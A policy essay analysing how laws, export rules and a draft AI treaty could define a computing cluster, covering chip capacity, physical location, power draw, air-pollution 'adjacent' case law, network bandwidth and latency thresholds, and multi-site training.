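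Scher and colleagues still treat speed as the main measure and write that memory matters less overall. Their unit, the H100-equivalent, is a unit of speed, so "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" makes sense only because a later sentence gives the figure as 1,280 GB. Stating the memory limit only in gigabytes would be clearer.

US export rules also combine TPP with a measure of memory. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reviews license applications for certain chip sales to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule limits how fast data can move in and out of memory, while MIRI uses how much the memory holds.

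An earlier official formula, CTP, went out of date. The US government had long used it to rate computers for export, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Officials from several departments concluded that CTP could no longer keep up with changes in computer design and replaced it with a new formula. CTP gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specially ordered high-performance machines that mattered much more for national security. TPP could also become outdated if chip designs change enough, which is a reason to put the formula in an annex that regulators can update.

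### Why capacity needs another test

None of these refinements defines where a cluster ends. Any collection of chips has a combined capacity, including collections that nobody would call a cluster. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of all the AI chips in the world at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which is more than a hundred times the 10^20 threshold.

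Anyone who calculates a cluster's capacity must first use some other criterion to decide which chips to count. For its catalog of large machines, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) counts the chips on one continuous campus, then multiplies their number by their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies the same unit to all the chips a company uses, rather than the chips it owns. An applicant for an export license totals the capacity of the chips in a shipment. The Commerce Department's definition of a supercomputer covers the combined capacity within 41,600 cubic feet, while its proposed cluster rule covered the combined capacity of machines on the same fast network.

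Widening a cluster's boundary can only raise its total processing capacity, so a company near the threshold will argue about which chips fall inside the boundary. If Alder moves 40 of its 80 chips to a subsidiary, rents some out or trains one model on chips in two buildings, the TPP of each chip stays the same, and the total depends on which chips the definition counts.

The test accounts for improvements in hardware once another test has fixed the cluster's boundary. Suppose Birch replaces its 20 H100s with 20 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which are about four times as fast. That group of machines would then have a capacity of about 80 H100-equivalents, so it would exceed a limit of 50 H100-equivalents while staying under a limit of 50 chips.

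Even after fixing a cluster's boundary, drafters have to decide which chips to count. The 2023 export rule exempts chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers, if their TPP is below 4,800. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and would count any that someone could configure for AI. Under their approach, a university building containing 64 gaming cards with a TPP of 4,000 each would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, whereas under the export rule's exemption its counted capacity would be zero.

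## Defining a cluster by physical location

The most obvious way to define a cluster is to draw a boundary around a place and count the chips inside. This often works, because engineers have their own reasons for keeping a cluster in one place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that copper cables between racks reach only about 3 meters, and that the optical cables operators use for the next layer of the network reach about 50 meters. Large clusters also need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

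A drafter who defines a cluster by location still has to decide how large an area counts as one location. Existing rules and databases use areas ranging from a large room to several kilometers across.

### From a box to a campus

The smallest unit used to define a cluster by location is a volume. The US export definition of a supercomputer sets a threshold of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet or less. According to a note from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that volume corresponds to racks 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet tall covering 6,400 square feet of floor, or 400 racks. It may include empty floor between racks, and adjacent floors if the machine occupies more than one. A "system" means equipment that operates together to perform a function, so a room full of unrelated computers isn't a supercomputer, whatever their combined speed.

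About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision. At four eight-chip servers to a rack, they fit in 47 racks, so an ordinary cluster of that size easily falls within the definition's limit of 41,600 cubic feet. An operator could escape the definition by spreading the chips out. Sixty-eight volumes of 41,600 cubic feet, each with just under 100 petaflops, could together hold about 101,000 H100s on roughly ten acres of floor, enough to reach the threshold in the 2023 executive order. The longer cables would cost more but would add only a microsecond or two of latency.

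Whether an operator can avoid the limit by spreading out its racks depends on the words "may include". If officials can leave out the empty floor and count only the racks, spreading them out doesn't help, because any 400 of them still exceed the limit. If the empty floor always counts, the operator avoids the limit. A concentration limit that borrowed the volume test would have to specify whether empty floor counts. It would also need a 16-bit figure in place of the 64-bit one, because the 64-bit figure suits scientific computing better than AI.

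A building is easier to identify than a volume of space because it has walls, an address and usually a permit. But a company can get around a per-building limit by putting up another building next door. Meta's 18,000-chip clusters each fill a building, and no technical barrier prevents Meta from connecting neighboring buildings with fast cables.

The executive order's phrase "a single datacenter" suggests one building but could cover a whole site. Meta's 11-building Hyperion site could therefore count as one data center or eleven. If each building held 90,000 H100s, the site would hold 990,000, but its owner would have had nothing to report if each building counted separately. MIRI's draft treaty is similarly unclear. Its examples show that "physically co-located" covers chips in the same building, but they don't address two buildings on opposite sides of a street. The treaty's joint-use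 clause would probably cover those buildings if their chips worked on the same job.

A definition can also use a larger unit, a piece of land. The contiguous-campus rule that Pilz and colleagues use puts all of Hyperion inside one boundary but splits a campus if the company doesn't own a strip in the middle. Epoch AI's 10 km rule avoids that problem. A legal rule based on distance would have to say whether to measure from the chips, the walls or the property line, and whether distances chain. If they do, a 10 km rule would treat ten buildings spaced 9 km apart along a highway as one cluster 81 km long. A rule based only on distance would also add up the chips of unrelated neighbors.

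### What inspectors can find from outside

The strongest argument for a location test is that inspectors can check it by entering a building and counting the chips. Satellite images can show them which building to enter, and Harack and colleagues point out that satellites work without the cooperation of the country under inspection.

How well this works depends heavily on the data center's size. MIRI's notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website give rough estimates for four sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that smaller data centers are harder to find because data centers differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, and small ones use the same cooling equipment as other buildings. The power figures in the table assume 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the range between Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate and that of Teague and colleagues.

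| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | MIRI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Very large plant | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 to 15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 150 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; it all fits in a 12-meter container | Possibly quite difficult |

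Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts. That figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact cutoff, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. But the reasoning about cooling equipment supports the classifier's results.

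Electricity records can also help find data centers in the same size range. Data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar load patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to check. Searching among 100-kilowatt customers would be much harder because there are millions of them.

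These estimates assume that nobody is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They infer a rough ceiling from sales data, estimating that perhaps a million of 20.2 million AI chips would still have no known owner after a thorough search. Teague and colleagues looked at putting a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe obstacle. They consider underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places.

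Finding a data center also doesn't show what is in it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so someone still has to go inside to check.

All of this favors a location test with a high threshold. A cluster of 101,000 H100s draws at least 100 megawatts and is hard to hide. MIRI's 16-chip limit is about 600 times smaller than the size at which satellites can reliably detect clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as two or three home car chargers. MIRI expects enforcement at that size to be challenging and relies on other tools, such as mandatory reporting, chip distributors' sales records and interviews with data center technicians. Its notes also describe a staged version, in which countries would centralize clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents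 in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. MIRI compares this to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. The drawback is that owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

### Power draw as a stand-in for chips

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act goes further and uses electricity as part of the definition, with its lines at 20 megawatts for a whole facility and 20 kilowatts for a single rack. (Liquid cooling can take the place of the rack figure.)

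Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly 13,000 to 20,000 H100s, so the bill covers sites five to eight times smaller than those the executive order covered. Twenty megawatts is also twice the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. The rack figure separates AI halls from ordinary ones fairly well. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so two in one rack reach the limit, and a 72-chip Blackwell rack far exceeds it.

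An official can read these numbers off a building permit or a utility contract before any chips arrive, which suits a ban on construction. They work less well as a measure of computing power. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a 20-megawatt site can become more capable with each generation of chips without crossing a legal threshold. The test can also cover buildings without AI chips. A 25-megawatt data center that stores bank records qualifies if its owner equips a single rack for 20 kilowatts. Conversely, an operator could stay below the rack limit in a building of any size by putting one air-cooled H100 server in each rack. That building would be covered only if it met the bill's alternative test, AI use "at scale".

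### The dispute over "adjacent" in air pollution law

The bill's location test covers "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control. American air pollution law has used similar wording for decades, and companies and regulators have fought over it for most of that time. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that can emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year generally needs an operating permit. Regulators add up the emissions of several facilities if they belong to the same industry, stand on "contiguous or adjacent properties" and are under common control. Owners therefore have a reason to split a plant into parts that can each emit less than 100 tons, just as they would have a reason to split a cluster.

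When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote this test in 1980, it considered asking whether facilities also worked together. It decided against that because the question would have "embroiled the Agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". In practice it soon began asking anyway, under the heading of "adjacent". A list in the Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012) shows how far this went:

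- In 1980, EPA treated two facilities 1.8 miles apart as one source of pollution because a pipeline joined them and neither made products independently.
- In 1997, it did the same for a pump station and a production site 21.5 miles apart, on opposite sides of a lake.
- In 1999, it wrote that distance alone didn't rule out combining a mine with a plant 35 to 40 miles away, again because of a pipeline.
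- The same year, it treated two fuel terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because they had no working relationship.

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied it. The wells were between 500 feet and 8 miles from the plant, spread over about 43 square miles. Summit owned the pipelines but not the land between the sites. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, and adding any one well would have pushed the total over 100. EPA decided that the plant and wells were one source because they worked together to make a single product.

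The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind Michigan and three other states, disagreed by two votes to one. Judge Richard Suhrheinrich wrote for the majority that "adjacent" refers only to physical nearness, citing dictionaries, the word's Latin roots and EPA's own choice in 1980. The majority reasoned that two places are no closer together because they do business with each other. It also thought the case supported critics of EPA's method, since deciding it had taken nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls. The court sent the case back to EPA to decide whether the wells were close enough to count as adjacent in the ordinary sense.

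Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. In her view, EPA had considered distance, using the sites' working relationship to judge how near was near enough, a question the word "adjacent" leaves open. She also pointed out that the relationship was physical, because dedicated pipelines ran between the sites. "Two objects that are physically connected fall next to each other along that connection," she wrote. I think the majority has the better reading of "adjacent", but Moore's point about physical connection matters more for data centers, because a private fiber line resembles a pipeline.

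In December 2012 Stephen Page, in *Applicability of the Summit Decision*, told EPA's regional offices to follow the ruling in Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky, and to keep considering working relationships everywhere else. Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck that policy down in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required it to apply the same policy nationwide. In 2016 EPA wrote a rule for oil and gas under which sites are adjacent if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment.

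For every other industry, EPA eventually adopted the Sixth Circuit's view. Anne Idsal (2019) wrote in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* that EPA would consider only physical proximity. Properties separated by a road can still be adjacent, but a working relationship can't make distant properties adjacent. Idsal didn't set a fixed distance and left state regulators free to interpret the word differently. EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance* page still gives this interpretation.

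In July 2026 three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue Vantage and VoltaGrid, the developers of two data center campuses in San Antonio. According to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action*, the developers used four permits meant for minor sources to build two gas-fired power plants and 151 backup diesel generators, which together could emit about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged*, a legal analysis, describes the central question as whether each data center and its dedicated power plant are one source or two.

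### Whether a fiber cable connects two sites

Alder's buildings are 300 km apart, so they aren't adjacent under any of these readings. Under the moratorium bill, which adds "or otherwise connected", they could still count as one cluster if Alder leases a fiber line between them.

There is a good case that "otherwise connected" covers data centers linked by cable. *Summit* depended on the meaning of "adjacent", which describes position, whereas "connected" does not. If the air rules had included "otherwise connected", EPA would very likely have won, since Summit's pipelines connected every well to the plant. Idsal's memo also relies on the standard principle of legal interpretation that each word should add something. She argued that "adjacent" must therefore mean more than "contiguous". By the same logic, "otherwise connected" has to include some sites that neither touch nor lie near each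 other, and a cable is an obvious way to connect two data centers.

A company would answer that the phrase follows two words about land, so it should cover links of the same kind, such as a private road or a tunnel. It would add that practically every data center has an internet connection, so if any cable is enough, all of a company's data centers in the country become one site. The oil industry's trade association made the same objection in *Summit*, warning that there was "little foreseeable limit" to combining facilities that pipelines joined.

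A court would probably count dedicated links but not the public internet. Microsoft's line between Wisconsin and Atlanta would then count as connecting the two sites. Other cases would be harder to classify. Alder could lease its own fibers in a cable or buy guaranteed capacity on a telephone company's network. Both would carry the same data at the same speed, but only the leased fibers look like a dedicated connection. The bill doesn't give the Secretary of Energy power to define the phrase, and in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the question could stay open until a judge decided it.

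Whether two data centers count as separate or connected matters most for medium-sized sites. Two 15-megawatt data centers with liquid cooling are each below the bill's 20-megawatt line if they are separate, but if they are connected, their combined 30 megawatts is well above it. Each could hold 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. The "at scale" route might cover them individually, but that phrase is also undefined.

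Slow decisions are a further problem. Five years of letters about gas wells was tolerable because the wells stayed where they were. But a company can switch on a link between two data centers in an afternoon, train a model across them in a few months and switch the link off again. The training run would be over before officials had decided whether the sites were connected.

The oil and gas rule suggests a better approach because it gives a specific distance. A concentration limit could count all chips under common control within a stated distance, measured between the outer walls of the buildings, and specify whether two buildings farther apart than that count together if a third building between them is close enough to both. It could drop "otherwise connected" and cover cables in a separate clause with a stated speed. Alder's two buildings would then be separate under the location test,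 and whether its leased line counted would depend on how much data it could carry.

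## Defining a cluster by network bandwidth and latency

Suppose Alder's leased line between its two buildings runs at 100 Gbit/s. MIRI's draft treaty would count the buildings as one cluster, because its network test covers anything above 25 Gbit/s. The Commerce proposal, with a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, would treat them as separate. The executive order's network test would also treat them as separate, because it covered networking of "over 100 Gbit/s" and the line runs at exactly that speed.

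A network test matches how clusters are built more closely than a test of ownership or location does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes high-bandwidth communication between AI chips as an important point for verification. But a figure in Gbit/s can refer to several different things.

### Which bandwidth a law could mean

A hypothetical data center has 120,000 H100s in two halls. Each hall holds 7,500 eight-chip servers, and every chip has its own 400 Gbit/s network connection. Two cables, each rated at 100 Gbit/s, join the halls. Each hall has a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the two together have 1.2 × 10^20. The executive order's threshold was 10^20, so the owner would have had to report only if the halls counted as one cluster.

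| What the inspector measures | Result for this data center |
|---|---|
| One port: the fastest single connection | 400 Gbit/s |
| One node: all the connections of one server | 3,200 Gbit/s |
| The sum: all the connections of all servers | 48 million Gbit/s |
| The narrowest cut: everything that crosses between the two halves | 200 Gbit/s |

The port figure is the easiest to check because the manufacturer publishes it, but it is easy to get around. A server with eight 100 Gbit/s cards can send 800 Gbit/s without any port "over 100 Gbit/s". The word "port" is also ambiguous, since a 400 Gbit/s port often consists of four 100 Gbit/s lanes that an operator can split among four machines.

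Adding up all of a node's connections closes that gap, but the law then has to define a node. In a 72-chip Blackwell rack, each of the 18 trays has about 3,200 Gbit/s of networking to outside the rack, for a total of about 57,600 Gbit/s. If each tray is a node, the much faster NVLink connections between trays also count.

MIRI's draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, is the only one of these texts that specifies how to calculate aggregate bandwidth, which it defines as "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis". A single 100 Gbit/s link exceeds its limit of 25 Gbit/s. So would 251 servers with 100 Mbit/s connections, because their links add up to 25.1 Gbit/s, and those servers could be workstations in different towns on ordinary broadband. The sum rises with the number of machines even if every link is slow, so it partly measures the size of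 the group, which the capacity test already covers.

The total bandwidth also depends on how an inspector counts it. Many server network cards run at 25 Gbit/s. One cable of that speed between two servers is exactly at the treaty's limit, so it is allowed. If the inspector counts both directions, as NVIDIA does for NVLink, or counts the port at each end, the same cable counts as 50 Gbit/s and the two servers are a networked cluster.

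Bisection bandwidth comes closest to what limits a training run. It is the bandwidth between two roughly equal halves of the cluster, divided in whatever way makes that bandwidth lowest. If the halves could be very unequal, an owner could attach one spare server by a slow cable and claim that the whole cluster has low bisection bandwidth. To measure bisection bandwidth, an inspector needs a map of the network, which no specification sheet provides. Finding the division with the least bandwidth is a hard computing problem in an arbitrary network, but real data centers are built in layers and their designers know where the weak points are. In Meta's networks, for example, the usual weak point is the boundary of each local network, which has 4.5 times as much bandwidth inside as leading out.

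### Transitively connected machines

The American texts require the machines to be "transitively connected", directly or through a chain of other machines. Drafters need this rule because servers usually connect through layers of switches rather than directly to each other. The texts don't specify a method of measurement.

An inspector can apply the rule by listing every link in the network, crossing out those at or below the threshold, and counting each group of machines that remains connected as one cluster. In the data center with two halls, the two cables between the halls each run at exactly 100 Gbit/s. Under the executive order's threshold, she would cross out both and find two clusters, neither large enough to report. If she treated the cables as one 200 Gbit/s connection, she would find a single cluster above the capacity threshold. The order's wording, "data center networking of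 over 100 Gbit/s", fits either reading.

Replacing the two cables with a single 400 Gbit/s cable would join the halls into one cluster under both readings. Yet each hall has 60,000 chips, so each chip's share of that cable would be less than 7 Mbit/s, about one sixty-thousandth of its own connection. A chain of fast links can therefore join groups of chips that have very little bandwidth per chip between them.

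The chain of connections also has no natural end. The executive order limited it to a "single datacenter". The Commerce proposal had no such limit, and telecommunications companies run links faster than 300 Gbit/s between cities. Two competitors whose data centers both had fast connections to the same provider would be transitively connected, unless the undefined phrase "data center networking" excludes those links. A better rule would end the chain at equipment that serves the general public, or where one company's control ends.

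### How long one exchange of updates takes

These thresholds are easier to judge as waiting times. Take a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips sends out one update for each parameter after every step and receives the combined updates of all the groups. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per update:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB = 10,736 gigabits

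Dividing by the speed of the link gives the time for one exchange, assuming that the link carries data both ways at once.

| Speed of each link | One link for the whole group | One link for each of 16 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Gbit/s | 36 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 107 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 30 hours | 1.9 hours |

The last column assumes a group of 128 chips in 16 servers, where each server holds a sixteenth of the model and sends its share over its own link. This group size is realistic because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Meta used it for most of the initial training of its 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

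*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives about 10 seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for one training step. If the chips sit idle while they exchange data, a single 300 Gbit/s link lengthens each step from 10 seconds to 46, and a 100 Gbit/s link lengthens it to nearly two minutes. At 25 Gbit/s, a step takes about 44 times as long as it would with an instant exchange, so a two-month training run would last more than seven years. MIRI's figure would slow ordinary training methods by roughly this much if it applied to all the traffic between two groups.

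If the threshold applies to each server instead, the exchange at 100 Gbit/s takes 6.7 seconds, less than the step itself, and engineers can overlap much of it with computation. A company could therefore give every server exactly 100 Gbit/s, stay outside the executive order's wording, and lose little time on these exchanges. The Llama figures support the same conclusion. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group of 128 chips had to move about 131 GB per second in each direction, which is roughly 66 Gbit/s per server.

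That is a minimum because it leaves out the traffic among the 16 servers that share one copy of the model, and this traffic may need faster links. However, training methods that need less communication would shorten every time in the table.

### Latency

None of the five definitions includes latency. A message takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, so it needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cover the 300 km between Alder's buildings, 5.6 milliseconds to travel between Wisconsin and Atlanta, and 100 milliseconds to go halfway around the world (about 20,000 km). For the 671-billion-parameter model on a 100 Gbit/s link, an exchange already takes 107 seconds, so even a 100-millisecond delay would add only 0.1%.

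The break-even point is the message size at which the link needs as long to send the data as the first bit needs to arrive. On a 100 Gbit/s link from Wisconsin to Atlanta, it is:

100 Gbit/s × 0.0056 seconds = 0.56 gigabits = 70 MB

Latency dominates for messages much smaller than 70 MB. A full set of updates for this model is about 19,000 times larger.

Latency matters more when chips exchange small messages many times in each step, as they do in tensor parallelism. Epoch AI estimates the delay per step for this method as

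4 × number of layers × latency

because each layer has two matrix multiplications, and the chips go through every layer once forward and once backward. With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the delay is about 4 milliseconds per step. Epoch calls latency negligible for current training runs. It expects a "latency wall" only at around 400 trillion parameters, assuming a three-month run that processes 4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per step.

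By the same formula, a distance that raises latency to 5.6 milliseconds would increase the delay to 2.7 seconds per step and lower the limit on model size to about 580 billion parameters, or a training run of roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still 40 times the size at which MIRI's treaty would ban training runs. In practice, engineers wouldn't use tensor parallelism between Wisconsin and Atlanta, because it also needs enormous bandwidth. But latency alone wouldn't stop them from training a dangerous model that way.

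Drafters have probably left latency out of cluster definitions mainly because bandwidth usually becomes a problem long before latency does and is printed on equipment. Latency changes with the length of the message, the number of switches it passes through and how busy they are.

A latency condition would also be easy to avoid. Suppose a law counted two groups of chips together only if a message could pass between them in under 50 microseconds. An owner could install a 10 km reel of fiber between two neighboring halls, which would add 50 microseconds of delay and leave the bandwidth unchanged. Training would run at almost the same speed if the halls exchanged data only once per step.

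Latency does help in checking a chip's location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method in which trusted servers send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 100 microseconds proves that the chip is no more than 15 km away, or about 10 km if the signal went through ordinary fiber. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to build and maintain for several years. Although an owner can delay a reply, they can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show how far away it is. As long as the chip's secret key is secure, a regulator could use this method to apply a location test without measuring from walls or property lines.

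Article VII of MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would let inspectors restrict bandwidth and latency between chips at monitored sites, so that the chips can serve users but not train large models. This restriction applies to clusters the treaty already covers and does not affect which chips count as a cluster.

### What a link could carry and what it does carry

Lawyers could also argue about whether a network test refers to what a link could carry, what its operator has set it to carry, or what it actually carries. An operator can use software to limit a 400 Gbit/s port to 100 Gbit/s and remove the limit a few minutes later. The American texts use the "theoretical maximum" for computing capacity but have no matching phrase for the network.

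In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small experiment, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, that shows how much these quantities can differ. They rented two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each, joined by a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded network traffic every 15 seconds, and they averaged the readings over five minutes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For inference, which means running a finished model for users, they generated text, images and short videos.

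Training traffic averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. Once the model had loaded, inference traffic stayed under 1 MB per second, with text at around 10 KB per second and images peaking at about 700 KB per second. Average training traffic was therefore at least 2,000 times inference traffic.

In bits, the training traffic was 16 to 24 Gbit/s. So the same link was at 100 Gbit/s by capacity, well over MIRI's limit of 25, and just under the limit by average use, even though it was carrying exactly the kind of traffic the limit is meant to catch. The average also hid short bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin believe the true pattern was a series of spikes close to the link's full speed. (Four A100s are far too few to reach the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so the comparison concerns only the network test.)

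Capacity is the best basis for a definition because an inspector can read it off the equipment, and it doesn't change when a training run starts or stops. A law that relied on settings would need a way to stop operators from changing them. Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch that allows either 1 Mbit/s or 400 Gbit/s, which inspectors could watch with a camera. Loading the 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so they would let operators switch to the high speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

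The experiment's purpose was to test a cap on traffic. The idea dates from 2024, when Kulp and others proposed a "fixed set": a group of chips with fast links to each other and only slow links to everything else. Ansari traces a similar proposal to a request for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would hold communication outside an approved group below 1 GB per second (8 Gbit/s). Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a much lower limit of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between servers. They found that a hard cap of 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s) would keep their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At that speed, one exchange of updates for the 671-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 days.

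They list many reasons for caution:

- They used four chips and small models, while companies serve users from groups of dozens of chips or more. The links inside their servers were about 20 times slower than those in typical training clusters.
- The operator's own software reports the traffic, so the operator could easily fake it.
- They didn't test reinforcement learning, which combines a large amount of inference with a little conventional training and might stay under the cap. They also left out methods that update only a small fraction of a model's parameters, and uses such as weather simulation.
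- Loading a model exceeds the cap, so operators would need an exception.
- The cap does nothing about training inside a group of chips that is big enough to train a model by itself.

A bandwidth threshold of 8 Mbit/s would be too low to define a cluster. Most home broadband is faster, so a rule that joined any machines with a link above that speed would turn nearly every computer on the internet into one cluster. Such a low limit makes sense only for chips that inspectors have already found. A definition needs a threshold well above the speed of ordinary internet connections but below what training requires. The right level is uncertain, and in April 2026 Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing legitimate scientific computing.

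### How a fixed figure ages

Any threshold set in Gbit/s will be a smaller fraction of a typical network connection within a few years. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), network bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years, from 400 to 800 Gbit/s and now toward 1,600. In the presentation *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (2026), Shah, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, gives 800 Gbit/s as the current requirement for AI network cards and 1,600 to 3,200 as the future one. The Commerce figure of 300 Gbit/s was three quarters of an H100's network connection, but it is less than a fifth of a 1,600 Gbit/s connection.

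As ordinary equipment gets faster, a fixed network threshold no longer distinguishes AI clusters from other data centers. Under the American texts, once almost every server passes the network test, only the capacity test still separates the two. MIRI's treaty is more vulnerable to this problem, because passing the network test is enough by itself to group chips that are far apart.

Raising the bandwidth threshold every few years would keep pace with the equipment, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. If developers learn to train across slower links, a threshold already too high to catch them would become even less useful if raised. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments might then have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

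The 2022 US export controls restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed of their links to other chips, with a threshold of 600 GB per second. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with 400 GB per second links. The National Law Review (2023) reports that the revised rules of October 2023 removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter for identifying restricted chips.

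An agency can update a technical threshold faster than a legislature can. The executive order left revisions to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department said in its Federal Register notice that it expected changes "based on technological advancements". In a statute or treaty, the bandwidth figure could go in the same updatable annex as the TPP formula.

Drafters could also tie bandwidth to computing capacity instead of setting an absolute number. An H100 has 400 Gbit/s of networking for 990 trillion FLOP/s. A chip four times as fast needs 1,600 Gbit/s to keep the same ratio, so a threshold in Gbit/s per H100-equivalent would rise automatically with the hardware. Measured at the narrowest cut, it would also count the two halls described earlier as separate clusters, because they share 200 Gbit/s among 120,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart's numbers for Llama work out to about 8 Gbit/s per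 H100, a possible rough starting point for the threshold. The ratio wouldn't solve the problem of better training methods, which reduce the data each chip has to send.

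## Training one model across several sites

Developers have published two main ways to train one model on chips at separate sites. In per-step synchronization, the sites combine their results after every training step, which takes very high-capacity dedicated fiber links over long distances. In periodic averaging, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites merge their results, so far less data passes between them and a much slower connection is enough. A network test easily detects per-step synchronization but can miss periodic averaging.

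Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate "distributed" training, which spreads a run over several clusters, from "decentralised" training, in which a community contributes the chips. They say policy debates often conflate the two. The training method determines how much bandwidth a run needs, but whose chips an ownership test would add up depends on who takes part.

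### Synchronizing after every step

Epoch AI examined how a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run could synchronize its sites at every step. The run would use about ten times the power of today's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI picked 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center near each one, with 4,800 km of fiber joining them in a ring. The sites would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips and could finish a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in roughly 100 days. They would use ordinary data parallelism, with whole data centers in place of groups of chips. In each step, each site would process training text in proportion to its computing capacity. The sites would then pass their changes to the model around the ring in both directions until each had the total, so all 23 copies of the model would be identical when the next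 step began.

The required network speed depends on how long each training step lasts. Developers can lengthen a step by processing more text in it, but beyond a certain point the extra text adds little to training. Epoch extrapolated from published experiments to estimate that point at 1.1 billion tokens per step. At that size, the run's 2,000 trillion tokens take about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows just under 5 seconds per step. Epoch allotted 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, to the exchange between sites.

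Latency around the ring takes only 24 of those milliseconds. The rest goes to sending updates for 72 trillion parameters, which requires 6 million Gbit/s between each pair of neighboring sites. The links between Meta's regions already exceed this bandwidth, which Epoch called "mind-boggling".

The network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches). Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network's cost is unlikely to stop anyone. Epoch thinks the main drawbacks are additional points of failure, permits from many different authorities and more complicated software. It expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread out only when one place can't supply enough power.

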